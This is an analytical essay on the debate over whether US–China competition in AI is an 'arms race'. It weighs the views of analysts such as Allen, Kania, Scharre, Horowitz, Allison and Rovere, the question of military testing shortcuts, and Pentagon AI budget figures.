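In January 2019, Hass and Balin opposed calls to "decouple" the American and Chinese economies, which they thought would slow new discoveries, make American companies less competitive and raise prices for American consumers. They preferred a "small yard, high fence", choosing a few key technologies and protecting them aggressively. They also thought zero-sum thinking would stop the countries from learning from each other. Both countries had aging populations and could benefit from working together on AI that reads medical scans, but officials who saw every Chinese advance as an American setback would have little reason to collaborate.

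Hass and Balin also argued that AI was widening both countries' lead over everyone else. They cited a forecast by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 70% going to the United States and China. This is a good reason to doubt that one country's success requires the other's failure, but it is less reassuring about security. If no third country can keep up, each leader has only one serious rival to worry about, and Hass and Balin thought the two were already in an acute security dilemma.

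In March 2019, Justin Sherman, a cybersecurity policy fellow at the think tank New America, added an example of harm from race framing. He argued in Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* that the framing lay behind the Trump administration's proposal for sweeping export controls on AI. Such controls could cut American universities and businesses off from money and knowledge, and officials might be unable to separate military from civilian AI. Sherman wanted narrower measures, such as sanctions on Chinese organizations caught stealing American intellectual property. His example shows how a government could act on a winner-takes-all view, but it doesn't establish that the phrase "arms race" was the cause, since officials who had never heard the phrase might still want to restrict what a military rival can buy.

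Sherman's longer essay for New America, which HSToday summarized, also argued that "AI" is a catch-all for very different technologies. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, used this point to question the idea of winning. Machine learning is a set of methods used for everything from recognizing objects in pictures to composing symphonies, and they could not see what it would mean for a country to win at it, or even to be "better" at it.

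According to CNAS, the Chinese company DJI had 74% of the world market for consumer drones at the time, while the American company Nvidia designed most of the world's graphics processors, the chips most commonly used to speed up AI. There is no obvious way to combine these two leads into one score. Ding had to choose weights for his index, and different weights could produce a different leader.

But Pascal and Hwang also called American leadership in AI imperative and wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military and intelligence uses. It is hard to maintain "superiority" in AI if no country can be better at it than another. Their argument works better if it is limited to AI as a whole, since a country can still be ahead in a particular military use. Their recommendation fits this narrower argument, because they wanted the United States to keep competing while holding official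 talks with China and Russia on AI safety, military AI and the use of AI in nuclear command.

Both sides have since used the point about finish lines. In Lawfare, critics of the race metaphor argued that military AI is an accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed end. National security analysts have accepted that there is no single contest but still use the word "race". In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to innovate and another to bring AI into national security organizations.

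Interdependence does not prevent rivalry either. Britain and Germany traded heavily while building battleships to fight each other. China's policy in 2018 also combined the two. Ding described it as a half-open door, with the government welcoming foreign talent and technology while keeping foreign companies from gaining a foothold in China's AI industry.

### Allen's meetings in China

Gregory Allen gathered his evidence on four trips to China in the second half of 2018. He attended diplomatic, military and business conferences and met foreign ministry officials, leaders of military AI research, think tank scholars and company executives. His CNAS report came out in February 2019, before most of the debate over export controls and what winning the race would mean.

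Allen concluded that China's leaders, including President Xi Jinping, believed leading in AI was critical to future military and economic power. In October 2018, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, which holds such sessions only on high-priority subjects. Xi told its members that China had to lead in the most important AI technologies and control them itself.

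Allen also met Chinese officials who feared an arms race. One worried that governments would be more willing to attack each other if they could send machines and risk no casualties. A senior scholar at a military think tank favored something like arms control for AI, though he thought it would be very difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Some of these concerns were public. At a conference in Beijing, Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, called for countries to cooperate to prevent the threat from AI. CAICT urged the Chinese government to avoid AI arms races.

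Meanwhile, China was developing military AI. In early 2018 its defense ministry set up two research centers for AI and unmanned systems, which together soon had more than 200 researchers. A Chinese company had sold the United Arab Emirates a small armed helicopter drone that it advertised as capable of autonomous precision strikes. Zeng Yi, an executive at one of China's largest defense companies, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025.

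People on both sides of the debate could therefore cite Allen. Vincent (2019), reporting for *The Verge*, emphasized the Chinese fear that a rush to put AI into weapons could start a war by accident. Allen described to him an official's scenario in which the use of a drone led to unintended escalation. For critics of race framing, this was a sign that Beijing might be willing to talk. Readers who thought the competition was real could point to Xi's speech, the research centers and the drone sales. Allen had connections to both groups. He thanked Toner and Hwang for their comments, and Graham Allison of Harvard, who warned about China's progress in a Belfer Center essay.

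Allen wrote that China's development and export of autonomous weapons and surveillance AI went against its stated goal of avoiding an AI arms race. He didn't think this alone proved its officials insincere, since governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. A government caught in a security dilemma would behave this way, but one that simply wanted to get ahead might make the same speeches in the hope that the other side would slow down. Diplomats at an international conference also have reasons to sound cooperative, and an executive who sells weapons has reasons to call them inevitable.

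In April 2018, China told the United Nations that it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But Allen noted in his CNAS report that China defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. China got favorable press coverage and could go on developing its weapons. Allen considered this the strongest sign that Chinese officials might not mean what they said about arms races.

American talk of an AI race could become self-fulfilling only if people in Beijing paid attention to it, and Allen's report showed that they did. Chinese government organizations routinely translated and analyzed American reports on AI, and CAICT had summarized one that Allen co-wrote. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, early American steps toward an AI strategy appear to have increased Beijing's fear of falling behind, and China's rise then encouraged calls for an American strategy.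 Neither account separates the effects of American rhetoric from those of American policy, and the clearest Chinese reactions that Allen recorded were to policy.

The most important was a reaction to interdependence. More than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors, and American parts made up about 35% of the component cost of a DJI drone. Sherman and others saw such ties as a reason to drop the language of a race, but Chinese leaders also saw them as a weakness. In 2018, American restrictions on selling chips and other parts to ZTE, a Chinese electronics company, quickly brought it close to bankruptcy. That November, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that China had to develop its own core technologies to avoid repeating the disaster. Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, had drawn the same lesson in April, noting that Americans controlled the market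 for chips and could stop selling them.

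## Military analysts who rejected the term "arms race", 2018 to 2021

In April 2018 Elsa Kania, the specialist on the Chinese military who had helped translate the 2017 plan, argued in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* that the term "arms race" was too simple. She accepted that the great powers were competing. The Pentagon was already using Project Maven's algorithms against the Islamic State, China's military was working on swarms and on software to support decisions aboard submarines, and Russia wanted smarter missiles.

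Kania objected that AI is a collection of techniques, not a weapon, and that its civilian uses might affect national security more than any weapon would. For example, automation could put enough people out of work to destabilize a country. She still called AI a strategic technology and pointed out that the United States, unlike China, had no national AI strategy. She argued that countries hoping to compete should recruit talent and fund long-term basic research.

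Kania was also pessimistic about arms control. By mid-April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. She thought no major military would give up such a promising technology. She also thought a ban would be very hard to verify because companies develop the technology openly and almost anyone can buy it; the Islamic State, for example, was already using commercial drones.

Kania preferred to look for ways to prevent accidents. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authorization, and later shared the technology openly. She suggested that rival militaries might similarly agree on testing standards and fail-safes for AI. The comparison is imperfect because thorough testing that makes a drone more reliable also makes it a better weapon, whereas a lock makes a rival's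 bomb safer without making it more destructive.

### How a race could make weapons less safe

A month later Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, questioned how much safety a country gains by being ahead. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted the American military's reasons for wanting better technology than any opponent, but he wrote that "superiority is not synonymous with security". The usual case for superiority is that it deters attacks, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, because they aren't deliberate. New military technology also spreads quickly, often to countries with lower safety standards, and complex systems interact in unplanned ways. Danzig therefore expected progress toward superiority to increase the risk of losing control. He thought that keeping "humans in the loop" would help little, and less over time.

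If Danzig was right, a country could test every weapon thoroughly, stay ahead of all its rivals and still become less safe. He wanted the United States to put more effort into planning for accidents, design systems that recover well from failure, and help its opponents control their own systems, for example through agreed accident reports and common contingency plans. He didn't conclude that it should stop seeking superiority.

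Paul Scharre was more concerned with haste. In *Killer Apps*, an essay that CNAS publicized in April 2019, he wrote that the real danger for each country was not falling behind. It was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. He explained how this could happen in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper for a workshop that the United Nations disarmament office helped organize. The steps are roughly these:

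1. A government fears that a rival will field an AI system first.
2. To save time, its military shortens testing and puts its own system into service early.
3. The system meets conditions that the tests didn't cover and fails in a way its makers didn't foresee.
4. The failure kills civilians or a rival's soldiers, and public anger makes it hard for leaders to back down.

Unforeseen failures are especially a problem for military AI because armies have so little realistic data to test it on. Waymo's self-driving cars had driven over 10 million miles on public roads, and the company was simulating another 10 million every day. Wars are rare, and no exercise fully reproduces one, so a system that does well in every exercise can still fail early in a war.

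Scharre gave several examples of automation going wrong. In two incidents in 2003, the highly automated American Patriot air defense system attacked friendly forces, and its human operators failed to stop it. In 2012, a runaway trading program at Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, more than the company's total assets. Regulators have since dealt with such failures by halting trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can halt a war in the same way. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was malfunctioning. Scharre worried that an officer with a more complex and opaque system might believe a false alarm.

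These cases are good evidence that automated systems fail in surprising ways and that human supervisors don't always catch the failure. They are weaker evidence about haste, since Scharre didn't trace any of them to fear of a rival. His examples of haste were civilian accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots, where he noted that a rush to market was a possible factor.

He also described a danger that better testing would not remove. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane, but changed their minds when it happened. An autonomous weapon programmed to follow the original decision would have worked as intended and attacked.

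### Uncertainty and the security dilemma

Governments fear falling behind partly because they don't know what their rivals can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Chris Meserole (2018) wrote that new military technology creates uncertainty about how rivals will use it and how powerful it will become. In the 1930s, every major power knew roughly what aircraft, radar and mechanized artillery could do, but not how Germany would use them until it overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, each superpower worried that the other might develop more powerful nuclear missiles, and an arms race followed.

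Meserole, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought AI created both kinds at once. Militaries were building it into tanks, submarines, command centers and supply systems, and nobody could reliably forecast its long-term progress.

Horowitz had observed that even the AI a rival already has is hard to assess. Scharre noted in his workshop paper that this makes it difficult to check whether a country is complying with an arms control treaty. Two drones can look identical but behave differently. In October 2025, he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that there may be no way to compare two swarming algorithms without a battle.

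A government that has held back on military AI can't easily prove it, so a rival that has heard for years about an AI race has little reason to change its mind. The claim that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling is therefore more plausible for software than for battleships, which a rival could count.

Meserole proposed ways to reduce uncertainty. Militaries could use war games to work out how a rival might use AI, and they could publicly demonstrate new capabilities, as China's navy had done that June with more than 50 drones. But a demonstration shows only what a government wants others to see, and it may frighten them. He also considered three policies to address uncertainty about future AI.

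| Policy | What it involves | Meserole's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Open trade in commercial AI; joint bodies to monitor military uses | The two countries are too suspicious of each other |
| Full competition | Strict export controls; more investment at home | Separating the supply chains costs too much, and each side learns less about the other |
| A mixture | Export controls on selected technologies; official channels to share information about them | Governments may choose the controls haphazardly |

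He called the mixture the "least worst" option. One version would leave trade in AI applications fairly free but restrict the advanced hardware needed to produce them. Those restrictions might create more suspicion than the official channels could remove, because ZTE's near-bankruptcy earlier in 2018 had led Chinese leaders to see American control of chips as a threat. Meserole did not share Kania's dislike of the phrase "arms race". He expected his policy to leave a limited AI arms race, which he thought far preferable to an unlimited one.

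### The argument from definition

Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, rejected the phrase "arms race" altogether in "The Frame Problem", an April 2019 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She argued that countries competing to research, adopt and deploy a technology across whole economies are not in one. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quoted her warning that military framing could lead to policies "that could escalate rivalry between states" and make conflict more likely.

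Roff's argument that the term is inaccurate doesn't show that using it is harmful. If the United States and China really were in an arms race, there would be more reason to worry about what their leaders said.

Kania, Roff and Scharre all relied on the observation that AI isn't a weapon, but this argument also has limits. States can have an arms race in weapons that depend on a general-purpose technology. Britain and France, for example, competed to build steam-powered ironclad warships in the nineteenth century, although the steam engine wasn't a weapon either. The useful question is therefore whether states are racing to build particular weapons, such as autonomous drones.

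Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, titled a 2019 law journal essay *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* The phrase had come to cover both autonomous weapons and national economic competition, so showing that the economic competition isn't an arms race leaves open whether there is one in autonomous weapons.

Analysts have continued to argue that the term "arms race" does not, by definition, fit AI. A writer for CEPA, a Washington think tank, called the phrase a symptom of "intellectual laziness", and CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) repeated the point that AI has no finish line. The argument has had little visible influence on official language. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, noted that the White House had titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

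### Scharre's spending test

Scharre also said that AI isn't a weapon, and in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he added a test based on military spending. He took his definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Two or more countries must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their military rivalry and not for domestic reasons. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defense policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20 to 25%.

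Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion in American military AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of a defense budget of over $700 billion. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most expect an arms race to involve an unusually rapid build-up.

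Scharre's 0.7% figure doesn't quite match Wallace's definition, which is about growth. It is AI's share of one year's budget, and AI spending could have been doubling annually. Scharre also gave no figure for China, although an arms race needs at least two countries. His conclusion was still reasonable for 2021, because even doubling AI research in a single year would have added less than 1% to the Pentagon's total spending.

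The current share depends heavily on what counts as AI. Scharre put it at roughly 1% in his interview with Rodriguez. Except for the first three rows, the estimates below come from the Pentagon's April 2026 request for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of the defense budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% |
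| 2025–26 | AI, Scharre's estimate | Not given | About 1% |
| 2026, requested | Autonomous systems and related technology | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027, requested | Collaborative autonomy and AI infrastructure only | $8.7 billion | 0.6% |
| 2027, requested | Drones and defenses against drones | About $70 billion | 4.8% |
| 2027, requested | "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

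The 2026 amount is from Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, and it was the first time the Pentagon had given autonomy its own budget category. For 2027, Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, listed $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* supplied the other part of the $8.7 billion. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the $70 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, and the largest figure is a heading in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). (The Pentagon has used that name alongside its old one since 2025.)

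The 0.6% estimate is too low because it leaves out AI inside other programs, and the 7.1% estimate includes much that isn't AI. Some AI spending has no label. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explained that commanders buy most of their software with money from the accounts that also fund training and maintenance. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the military and would gain from a separate AI budget, but his description shows why estimates of AI's share are so uncertain.

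Growth is a better test, and by that test the 2027 request looks much more like an arms race than the 2020 figure did. The Cipher Brief quoted Senator Joni Ernst as saying that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the whole request was 44% above the previous year's budget, far beyond Wallace's threshold.

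But $350 billion of that request and nearly all the money for the main drone program depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures. Without the $350 billion, the increase would be about 9% before inflation. Congress had passed neither of the two annual defense bills by early September, and in October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems.

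It is also unclear whether rivalry with China was the cause. The $350 billion included $113 billion to rebuild defense industries and $47 billion for munitions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* listed Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats alongside China, and put the recommended defense budget at 3.22% of GDP, substantially below the Cold War average.

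Total spending could also hide a rapid build-up of AI weapons. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was prepared to give up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. If China did the same, the two countries could build drones against each other as fast as their factories allowed while their defense budgets grew at a normal rate.

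### Commercial investment

A more basic objection is that companies, rather than armed forces, pay for most AI development. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an AI system and the Pentagon pays $200 million a year to use it. The defense budget shows only the $200 million, but a Chinese planner has to worry about everything the system can do. China's policy of military-civilian integration creates the same problem for American planners.

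Scharre wrote that counting private investment would produce a much larger total but weaken the case for calling the competition an "arms" race, since most of the money isn't for weapons. Wallace's definition supports him, because it excludes growth with commercial causes, however large, and companies invest mainly to attract customers.

This settles whether "arms race" is the right term, but not whether the competition is dangerous. A state that feels threatened responds to what its rival could do, and it may not care whether the rival's technology was first developed for advertisers. Commercial investment can therefore worsen a security dilemma without being part of an arms race. How much it does depends on how well armed forces absorb civilian technology. Scharre pointed out that they have often been slow to do so, and according to a figure Lackey cited, less than 1% of Pentagon contract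 money goes to the newer defense technology companies.

### Corner-cutting without an arms race

Scharre thought that "security dilemma" was the better term, and that the danger of corner-cutting remained. A military takes shortcuts because it wants to field something before a competitor does. It can want this even if its defense budget is normal and no competitor is close, so long as officials believe one is. It can skip tests on a program costing a few million dollars as easily as on one costing billions. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues implies the same, since it doesn't include spending.

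One reply is that armed forces are too cautious and bureaucratic to rush. They want weapons that work, and their technical standards are often stricter than commercial ones. Scharre answered that the military can take a long time over a program and still rush the part that matters. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, the department's top acquisition official, later called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

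Militaries also tolerate accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the armed forces. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, crashed four times during development and killed 30 people. Nineteen of them died in a crash caused by a dangerous airflow condition. Before that crash, the developers had carried out 33 of the 103 tests they had planned for the condition.

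The Osprey is Scharre's best evidence that a military will cut testing short, but it doesn't show that a foreign rival was the reason. The program manager blamed a funding deadline. If budget deadlines can make a program skip two-thirds of its tests, dropping the phrase "arms race" would remove only one of several sources of pressure. Officials can also lower their standards without skipping tests, by accepting more risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is about this possibility, which outsiders would find harder to detect.

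Scharre's advice was mostly about testing. He cited a 2019 RAND study that found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe, and he wanted the United States to improve them whatever China did. He also asked governments to stop claiming that an AI arms race existed, because this might encourage other countries to take shortcuts. He didn't want the United States to stop competing. Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, had written in 2020 that the only thing worse than fearing AI was fearing not having it. Scharre understood why officials trying to move a slow bureaucracy talked like that, but he thought they should be equally open about the risk of moving too fast.

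## The reply that the competition was real, 2018 to 2021

Kania and Scharre rejected the term "arms race" but agreed that countries were competing over AI. Other analysts cared much less about the term than about the competition. If the United States could fall behind China and so become less secure, they wanted officials to deal with that danger first.

### What a country gains by being first

Critics of race framing compared AI to electricity to suggest that everyone could benefit from it. Michael Horowitz made the same comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, but he found it less comforting because armies with the same technology can still differ in how well they use it. By the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move its forces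 quickly. In 1940 Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had found a much more effective way to fight with them.

How long such an advantage lasts depends on how easily rivals can copy it. For AI, Horowitz thought this would depend partly on the cost of hardware. Training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less, so a country that could not have built the algorithm may still be able to use it. He thought AI would also be easier to copy if it had civilian uses, because companies around the world copy products that make money. Railroads spread this way, too fast for any country to keep a lasting lead. Stealth aircraft, which only armed forces want, have spread much more slowly.

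Horowitz didn't know which pattern AI would follow, so he worked through both.

| | Military AI spreads quickly | First movers keep their advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Commercial products | Research that only armed forces can use |
| Computing costs | Within reach of many countries | Too high for all but the richest |
| Example | Image recognition | Software that coordinates a whole battle |
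| Main competitors | Many countries and companies | Leading powers such as the United States, China and Russia |
| Why states hurry | They have to race just to keep up | They fear that a rival's lead will last |

He expected security dilemmas in both cases. This is a problem for the critics, because defense ministers would then feel pressure to hurry even if journalists never used the phrase "arms race".

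In *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, September 2018), Horowitz predicted many AI arms races rather than a duel between the United States and China, as countries and sometimes violent groups adapted algorithms to particular tasks. Private companies in North America invested $15 billion to $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programs. Countries with advanced technology sectors, such as Canada, France and Singapore, could build on that work. More governments would then have a stake in regulating AI, but more would also have reasons to act alone. On this view, even a perfect agreement between the United States and China would leave most of the competition in place.

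His prediction relied on AI being software, which is only partly true. He had noted in an earlier article that AI could instead help the rich get richer if computing power stayed too expensive for most countries and companies.

Competition among many countries isn't necessarily calmer than competition between two. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described how several powers competed over oil, coal, chemicals and automobiles in the late nineteenth century. No country dominated, and the resulting uncertainty helped lead to the First World War. The comparison between AI and an industrial revolution can therefore support the national security side as easily as it supports the critics.

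The critics' best answer is that Horowitz's examples are mostly about using a technology well. Britain built the first aircraft carrier, and France already had its tanks in 1940, so both countries suffered from a lack of new ideas about how to fight, not from slow engineers. Horowitz thought that armed forces adopting AI would likewise need to recruit different people, change who gets promoted, and train staff to check that algorithms are reliable. A military can make all these changes without cutting back on testing.

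The CNAS analysts warned that belief in a large first-mover advantage could lead countries to put aside safety and reliability to be first. If military AI then spread quickly, they would have taken that risk for an advantage that soon disappeared.

### China's progress and the problem of restraint

Graham Allison, a Harvard professor of government who had written a book on whether the United States and China could avoid war, thought Americans were complacent. In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest in December 2019, he called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI. He expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years, and then China to catch up and quickly pull ahead.

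Allison grouped his evidence under six headings. The table gives one of his figures for each.

| Heading | Figure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Users of WeChat Pay and Apple Pay | 900 million | 22 million |
| Finance | Share of venture capital for AI, 2018 | 50% | 40% |
| Research and patents | AI patent filings in 2018, relative to the US | 2.5 | 1 |
| Competitions | Gold medals at a computing olympiad for secondary schools | 84 | 52 |
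| Talent | Computer science graduates per year | 185,000 | 65,000 |
| National environment | People very willing to share personal data for health and safety, compared with very unwilling | 5 to 1 | Evenly split |

He also cited a forecast by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 10% of AI papers in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

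Many of these figures measure size. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so we would expect it to produce more computer scientists, though the total does matter to an army that needs engineers. The number of people who pay with their phones is a poor measure of the quality of a country's AI. In facial recognition, Allison thought the United States had in effect conceded the race because of privacy concerns, which is different from being unable to compete.

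Allison acknowledged some of these limits, warning that patents vary in quality and noting that China was still behind in breakthrough papers. His forecast also depended on what kind of progress came next. If the 2020s were a decade of implementation, China's data and workforce would give it the advantage, as Kai-Fu Lee had argued. If the biggest advances came from breakthroughs, the United States would have the advantage because it could recruit researchers worldwide. The rise of large language models fits the second possibility better.

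Allison's more original argument was that China was unlikely to give up AI even if a foreign rival did, because the Communist Party thought it needed the technology to control 1.4 billion people and stay in power. He believed that AI could help authoritarian rule succeed where the Soviet Union had failed. The Party had already given four facial recognition companies access to a database of more than 1.4 billion photos of citizens.

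The critics can reply that if the Party wants AI mainly to control its own population, it isn't responding to the United States, and American restraint or haste will have little effect on what it does. Allison himself wrote that the United States had rightly chosen not to compete in this area. Chinese surveillance is a good reason to worry about human rights in China, but it doesn't justify deploying American drones early.

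The case against one-sided restraint is stronger for weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its 2021 final report. The report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* notes that countries had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. The commissioners argued that foreign inspectors could check compliance only with short-notice access to the code inside secret weapons, which states were unlikely to allow. They also thought that promises from Russia and China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mostly restrict countries that obey international law. Some analysts, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, still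 take a similar view of AI more broadly.

Critics such as Scharre agreed that verification was very hard. But the commissioners made an exception that helps the critics' case. They wanted Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, even though nobody could verify the promise. They reasoned that a government has less incentive to build a risky automated launch system if it is confident its rivals aren't building one.

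NSCAI called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but its commissioners described a situation in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. A system that could start a nuclear war by mistake is dangerous to its owner, so a state has its own reasons not to build one. The same may be true of an unreliable drone swarm. A state has much less reason to forgo a targeting algorithm that works well, so a promise to do so would mean little without inspections.

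Allison did not want an unlimited race either. He listed five questions that made him uneasy. The first was whether machines far smarter than people could cause a catastrophe. He was skeptical that they could, but no longer sure. Another, borrowed from Henry Kissinger, was whether small deviations in an AI's behavior could build up into catastrophic ones.

The other three questions came from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1945 President Truman asked his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to consider sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union. The effort failed, but Allison wondered whether the United States and China should explore something similar for military AI. He also noted that the nuclear race had plateaued once each superpower could destroy the other, and he could not identify an equivalent for AI. He then asked whether the two countries had shared interests they hadn't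 recognized, like those that led to the Cold War hotline and arms control treaties. He thought they could compete and cooperate at once, as Apple does with Samsung, its rival in smartphones and its largest supplier of parts.

### Rovere's case for the term

Crispin Rovere, an Australian public servant and professional poker player who had published on nuclear policy, thought Allison had failed to explain why so much depended on AI. Two months later, he tried to explain it himself in *Explained: The Artificial Intelligence Race is an Arms Race* (The National Interest, 2020).

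Rovere meant narrow AI that learns to pursue one goal within fixed rules, not AGI, which he thought might be 30 or 200 years away. His evidence came from games. Poker players can't see each other's cards, whereas chess and Go players can see the whole board. Even so, a program called Libratus beat the best professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and another called Pluribus later beat several professionals at once.

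Rovere saw war planning as a larger game of the same kind. A Chinese leader knows how many ships the United States has and what its published budgets contain, but not what its classified projects are or how its alliances will change. An AI that had simulated the rivalry trillions of times could find the investments that best exploited American weaknesses. He expected AI to make nearly all military decisions in wartime, and concluded that between two otherwise equal superpowers, "the one with the slightly worse AI loses every battle".

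Rovere's examples don't support this conclusion. In the chess match he described, AlphaZero beat the older program Stockfish in 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. The poker program Pluribus won an average of five big blinds (a standard bet) per hour, but a player with that advantage still loses many hands. Real superpowers also differ in geography, allies and number of ships, any of which could outweigh a small difference in software.

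War is also unlike a game in that nobody knows all its rules. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing itself because a simulated game of chess has the same rules as a real one. A simulation of a war in the Pacific is based on guesses about how such a war would work, so a planner that wins it trillions of times may have learned only how to win the simulation. Scharre's observation that armies have little realistic data for testing AI also applies to training it.

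Even if Rovere was right about the value of winning, his argument does not show that countries were building up weapons in response to each other, which is what Scharre's spending test tried to measure. American officials used "arms race" in Rovere's looser sense. Will Roper of the Air Force, for example, warned in a 2020 article of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China" (cited in Scharre, CNAS, 2021).

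Rovere's argument also gives the critics a reason to worry. If having slightly worse AI means losing every battle, a country that is behind has little to lose by deploying a dangerous system. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, this is a case of very high enmity, where the leader gives up the most safety to stay ahead. Rovere wrote in The National Interest that a solution for managing the race safely was "not yet apparent", but that the United States had to choose between putting AI at the center of its national effort and surrendering its primacy to China.

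### Urgency and the National Security Commission

A more practical argument for race talk was that large institutions rarely change without a sense of urgency. Horowitz noted in 2018 that American commanders spoke about AI much more than they spent on it. The Navy, for example, chose to fund a drone that would refuel crewed jets rather than an armed one that might have been able to operate in heavily defended areas. Horowitz thought comparing AI to the space race might help get the bureaucracy to act.

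NSCAI made this argument with more authority. Its 15 members included technologists, executives and academics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, who had warned of a "Sputnik moment" in 2017, was vice chair. The commissioners sent Congress an interim report on November 4, 2019. According to ASIS International's *AI Commission Charts Pathway Forward for U.S*, they complained that the government had underfunded research. Their priorities were research funding, military uses of AI, recruiting and training, protecting American technological advantages, and cooperation with other countries.

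Analysts in Washington welcomed the report. CNAS's *Artificial Intel* (2019) was subtitled "Time Is Not On America's Side". CSET agreed with NSCAI's commissioners that AI called for high-level diplomacy. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (March 2020) described the commissioners' work as accelerating American efforts "to win the AI competition".

NSCAI published its 756-page final report in March 2021. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that the government was "not organizing or investing to win" and that small budget increases and a few new jobs at the Pentagon would not be enough. But the commission rejected the comparison with the race to the moon that Horowitz had thought useful.

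Defense One (2021) reported that the commissioners wanted annual federal funding for non-defense research to reach $32 billion by 2026, and that Work thought the US military could lose its technical advantage within a decade. A second Defense One (2021) article reported that they also wanted at least $8 billion a year for Pentagon research and development. They wanted the armed forces to have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025.

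Some of the commissioners came from companies that stood to gain from such spending. Safra Catz, who called the report a "wake-up call", was chief executive of the software company Oracle. VentureBeat reported that two members abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

Schmidt evidently also collaborated on Allison's December 2019 essay. The essay quoted Schmidt, offered suggestions to help his commission, and thanked an anonymous technology leader for collaborating on the work. A later version, *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, appeared under both men's names. This doesn't weaken their evidence about China, but readers in 2019 could easily have mistaken one man's view for two independent warnings.

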